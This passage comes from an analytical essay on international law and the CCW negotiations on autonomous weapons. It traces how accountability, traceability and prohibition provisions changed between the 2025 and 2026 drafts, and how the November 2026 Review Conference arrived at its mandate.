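Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if they never struck a civilian. They argue that a machine reduces the person it kills to a pattern of data, and that human dignity requires a person to consider whether someone should die. The usual reply is that artillery also kills people whom no one has individually considered, and that people have carried out massacres at close range without respecting their victims' dignity. It is also unclear why a tank crew killed by an anti-tank munition would suffer less indignity than a soldier on foot. The dignity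 argument is a reason to want people to make these decisions, but it doesn't identify a rule of IHL that the weapons break.

The Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, Fyodor Martens, is the nearest thing to such a rule. Under the clause, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule applies. The December draft repeated the version in the CCW's preamble. Campaigners say that letting machines kill people offends both humanity and public conscience.

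Governments disagree about how much legal force the Martens Clause has. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called it an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology, but did not find that the law prohibited nuclear weapons in all circumstances. Public conscience, which the clause invokes, is also hard to measure. In a 2016 survey experiment, Michael Horowitz found that Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell when respondents were told that the weapons were more effective or that other countries were developing them. The clause gives governments a good reason to consider a ban, though it is weak evidence that existing law already contains one.

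### What the experts wrote about accountability

Box V of the December draft dealt with responsibility. It said that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable, because these duties "cannot be transferred to machines". It also said that states "must ensure individual accountability" for the use of autonomous weapons and should give personnel understandable controls, instructions and training. The draft required states to prevent and suppress violations, and to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents and taking appropriate action.

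The July 2026 draft kept these provisions largely unchanged. Its section on testing also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Brazil later said that every earlier version had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December draft did not use those words.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Report adopted on 4 September 2026 |
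|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of people and states | Cannot pass to machines, across the weapon's life cycle | Much the same | Measures on responsibility and accountability kept, references to design and development dropped |
| Investigating possible violations | States "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" | Much the same | Weakened in the chair's last full draft, a day before adoption |
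| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not mentioned | Required | Dropped |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Use prohibited | Prohibition lost, according to Brazil |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Much the same | Dropped |
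| Ethical considerations | States should ensure "due regard" | To be taken into account | Dropped |
| Weapons that target people | No ban | No ban | No ban |

On 2 September, states disagreed over the paragraph on investigations. Russia wanted to delete it as interference in states' internal affairs. The United States wanted to replace "must" with "should" because it regarded investigative mechanisms as good practice rather than a legal duty. Pakistan replied that the word "internal" already left each state free to organise its own mechanisms, and that customary law requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine agreed that the duty was part of customary law and denied that it fell solely within a state's internal jurisdiction.

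Pakistan and Ukraine were right about suspected war crimes. The Americans had a narrower point, since a duty to investigate particular allegations does not necessarily require a permanent body to examine every incident. The chair gave way the next day. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he said that the paragraph now contained only "the essence that is needed" and did not interfere in internal matters.

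Traceability was even more contentious that week. Pakistan argued that nobody could investigate a strike or hold an individual accountable afterwards unless the weapon was traceable and explainable. Russia said it didn't know what the terms meant in practice. Türkiye thought absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and asked for a qualifier such as "adequately". The United Kingdom explained that engineers use "traceable" to mean that someone can reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output, which is different from tracing a strike to the person who ordered it.

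The British distinction matters because even a perfect log of the software's reasoning might not show who approved the search area, and an investigator needs a record of both. Türkiye had said it was unsettled which individual bears responsibility and "on what factual basis". The chair answered that the group had included terms such as traceability for this reason, but those terms were gone two days later.

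Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. It says the final version refers only to IHL, whereas earlier drafts referred to all international law. The adopted phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is arguably somewhat wider than IHL, but narrower than Bangladesh and others wanted.

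The report retains a definition and legal reviews of new weapons, as well as the wording on control and human judgment. France listed reviews of modified weapons and the practical implementation of accountability among the missing elements. It also listed limits on a weapon changing its own mission, so any of those limits that remain are evidently weak.

### Would the text close the gaps?

None of the three versions would have changed the criminal law. "Individual accountability" in the December draft meant accountability in accordance with states' existing obligations. An operator who knowingly takes an unjustified one-in-three risk of destroying a family's car would be in the same position before the International Criminal Court as now. The colonel who left the fault report unopened would also escape criminal liability, because the draft created no offence of negligent command.

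The drafts would have done little more for claims against states. They confirmed that states are responsible, which was never seriously in doubt, but did not mention compensation, strict liability or who has to prove what. Even the December wording on investigations did not require a state to publish anything, so the United States could have argued that its unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike satisfied that wording.

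The July requirements of traceability and explainability came closest to addressing a real gap, because they could have produced evidence in the cases Guterres and Spoljaric described, where responsibility exists but is hard to establish. The adopted report is not binding, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that each "must" only reflects duties a state already has.

A treaty could do more if it required states to punish those who break it. The CCW's amended protocol on mines requires penal sanctions against people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules, so prosecutors must still prove intent. The 1997 mine ban goes further by requiring its members to use measures including penal sanctions to suppress any activity it prohibits. If a treaty on autonomous weapons did the same, launching a weapon that targets people could be a crime whether or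 not anyone meant to kill civilians. That would partly close the accountability gap for reckless operators, but only in states that joined and enforced the treaty.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. That is too strong, because an army that releases an uncontrolled weapon over a town is responsible for doing so. But human control makes it easier to show what a particular person knew and decided, which is a good enough reason to require it.

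### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, though officially on 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock that afternoon. By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 members, up from the 66 that Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted in August.

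The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. The legal news service JURIST reported that seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol, and that Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument. That is 22 more than in September, but "open to" is a looser standard than the support counted then, so the increase does not show that 22 more governments had changed their minds.

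Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but early in the week a clear majority backed the main proposal, which was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states supported finishing within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed after that.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
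| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
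| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Russia also reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", which disappeared along with "negotiate". The United States favoured voluntary norms and, according to the summary in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), was among the states that opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

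The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. States will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The disarmament group Article 36 had predicted a similar outcome, warning that Russia, the United States or others would probably veto negotiations or insist on negotiating something other than a legal instrument.

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, and his foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Switzerland defended the outcome by saying that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, called the result an empty agreement that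 would drag out discussions for years.

The Swiss have a point, judging by the group's mandates. In 2021, states asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and it was working under that mandate in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", and they have now asked for the instrument itself.

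The verb in a mandate matters less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, in a resolution that Russia itself sponsored, and five years later the committee produced a binding treaty. The word "instrument" doesn't rule out a treaty either, since the CCW's 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war began with a mandate to negotiate an "instrument". Formal negotiations can also fail. CCW members spent years negotiating on cluster munitions and gave up in 2011 without a protocol.

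The more serious weakness is that nothing commits states to a binding result. The cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, but the autonomous weapons group doesn't know what legal form its text will take. Either Russia or the United States can block both the text and its legal status in 2028. Supporters of a binding protocol may spend two years making concessions to secure it, then end up with a voluntary framework that contains them all.

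Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the members call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 members that wanted negotiations in September would be enough. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a protocol in the same way as the CCW itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia would therefore probably claim a veto when the protocol came up for adoption, instead of when negotiations were proposed.

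The General Assembly can decide by vote. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. A group of willing states could also negotiate on its own. Canada and others did this on mines after the CCW agreed only to modest restrictions in 1996, and they had a treaty ready to sign the following year. South Africa, South Korea and India have warned against splitting the work between forums. A treaty made outside the CCW would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. It would still limit which autonomous weapons its members' armies could use and, if it covered transfers, which ones their companies could export.
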